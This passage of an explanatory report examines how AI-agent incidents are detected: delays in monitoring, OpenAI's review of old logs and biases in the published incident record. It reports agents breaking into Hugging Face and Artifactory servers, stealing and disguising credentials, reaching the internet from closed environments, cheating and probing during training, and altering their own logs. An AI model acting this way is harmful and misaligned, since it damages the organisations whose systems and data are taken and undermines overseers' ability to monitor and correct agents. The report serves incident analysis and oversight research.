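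The September violation was also easier to recognise. Reaching the internet from a closed environment breaks a clear rule, whereas the agent at the Medicare portal was allowed to use websites and went too far on one of them. The 18-minute delay in September is therefore a poor predictor of how long it would take to notice a violation like the one at the portal. Even 18 minutes would still have been too long for some harms. The agents in July took only 26 minutes to pass Hugging Face's credentials around.

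OpenAI might have done better in July by using a check it already offered to customers. In its Codex tool, a second model can review actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI later tested this reviewer on a set of runs from the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The tests were preliminary and used runs that OpenAI knew to be harmful, but such a check would have acted before the harm, unlike an alert after 15 minutes.

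### Searching the old logs

After these incidents, OpenAI began searching its past records for others. The Indian Express reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. If each request took up 4.6 megabytes, the average for the traces measured earlier, 50 petabytes would hold about 11 billion requests. Nobody could read that much, so OpenAI uses AI models for the search and plans to give them more computing power.

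By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these cases may turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published how many of the warnings were correct, so the number isn't a count of incidents. But it suggests that the handful of cases known in August was far from complete.

A warning that comes months late can still be useful. An organisation that learns that an agent used one of its passwords can change the password to keep out anyone else who has found it. It can also look for things the agent left behind that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model came across key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. If someone had found and deleted this material in the six days after the earlier agents first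 stole the key, the later agents would have had to find another way in.

Late review can also find what a quick search misses. The agents had disguised much of the data they took from Hugging Face. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets that investigators found once they had worked out how to decode the traffic. The evidence had been in the logs from the start, but reading it took too long to do during an attack. The investigators used AI models for this too, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. Several commercial models refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers.

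Reviewing old runs can also reveal trends that an alert about a single run would not show. OpenAI's staff examined millions of old runs and found that cheating and probing had increased during training.

The limits come mostly from delay. Nobody can take back the source code that agents copied on 13 July. An organisation that gets a late warning may also have already deleted the logs it needs to investigate. If the Medicare portal kept its logs for 90 days, for example, its staff would have had six days left to save them when OpenAI's message arrived. If it kept them for 60 days, the logs would already have been gone. In that case, OpenAI could describe what its agent had sent, but the portal's staff could not confirm what the portal had returned.

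A late search also covers only stored records, so it misses runs by customers whose data OpenAI does not keep. It can't establish what a false entry conceals unless there is a second log to compare it with. Few deployers could pay $500,000 a day for such a search. A mail-order company with nine gigabytes of traces a day could search a year's records for a tiny fraction of that, but only if it had kept them and knew what to look for.

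### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The average delay in the table is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay, because an incident appears there only if someone noticed it, realised that an agent was responsible and made it public. Many incidents probably do not meet all three conditions.

The first step makes the average known delay too short. Suppose ten incidents happen in June, and people notice five within a day and the other five only after a year. A table compiled in October would include only the first five, so its average delay would be at most one day, while the average for all ten would be about six months. Incidents that take longer to notice enter the table later. The Medicare case became public only in September, and the search of OpenAI's logs may add more incidents from the same months.

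Incidents that people catch early often go unreported, which biases the record in the opposite direction. If a check blocks an agent's first harmful request, there is usually no victim and no report. The September training run is an exception, because OpenAI was already under close public scrutiny. For every such case, there may be hundreds that a company handled within minutes and never mentioned. Nobody can say which bias is larger without knowing how many incidents of each kind are missing.

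The type of harm matters too. Arora lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is likely to miss:

- slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic
- coordination that is visible only across several agents
- changes by an agent to its own logs
- the use of a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended

The Hugging Face intrusion involved at least the second and third, but it became known because it was large and noisy. Seven hundred agents broke into the servers of a technology company that had its own security team and AI tools to analyse its logs. A small firm might have noticed nothing or blamed a human hacker. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were only because OpenAI asked about the credentials.

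The companies in the table are also unusual. OpenAI appears three times, partly because it ran powerful models with reduced safeguards, but also because it has been more open than most companies about searching its logs. A company with no published incidents may have better-behaved agents, or it may not have looked for incidents. Most of the recent cases come from tests and training at AI companies. Only a few resemble the everyday work people delegate to agents. In that work, a wrong deletion like Andreas Keller's leads to a phone call weeks later and seldom to a published report.
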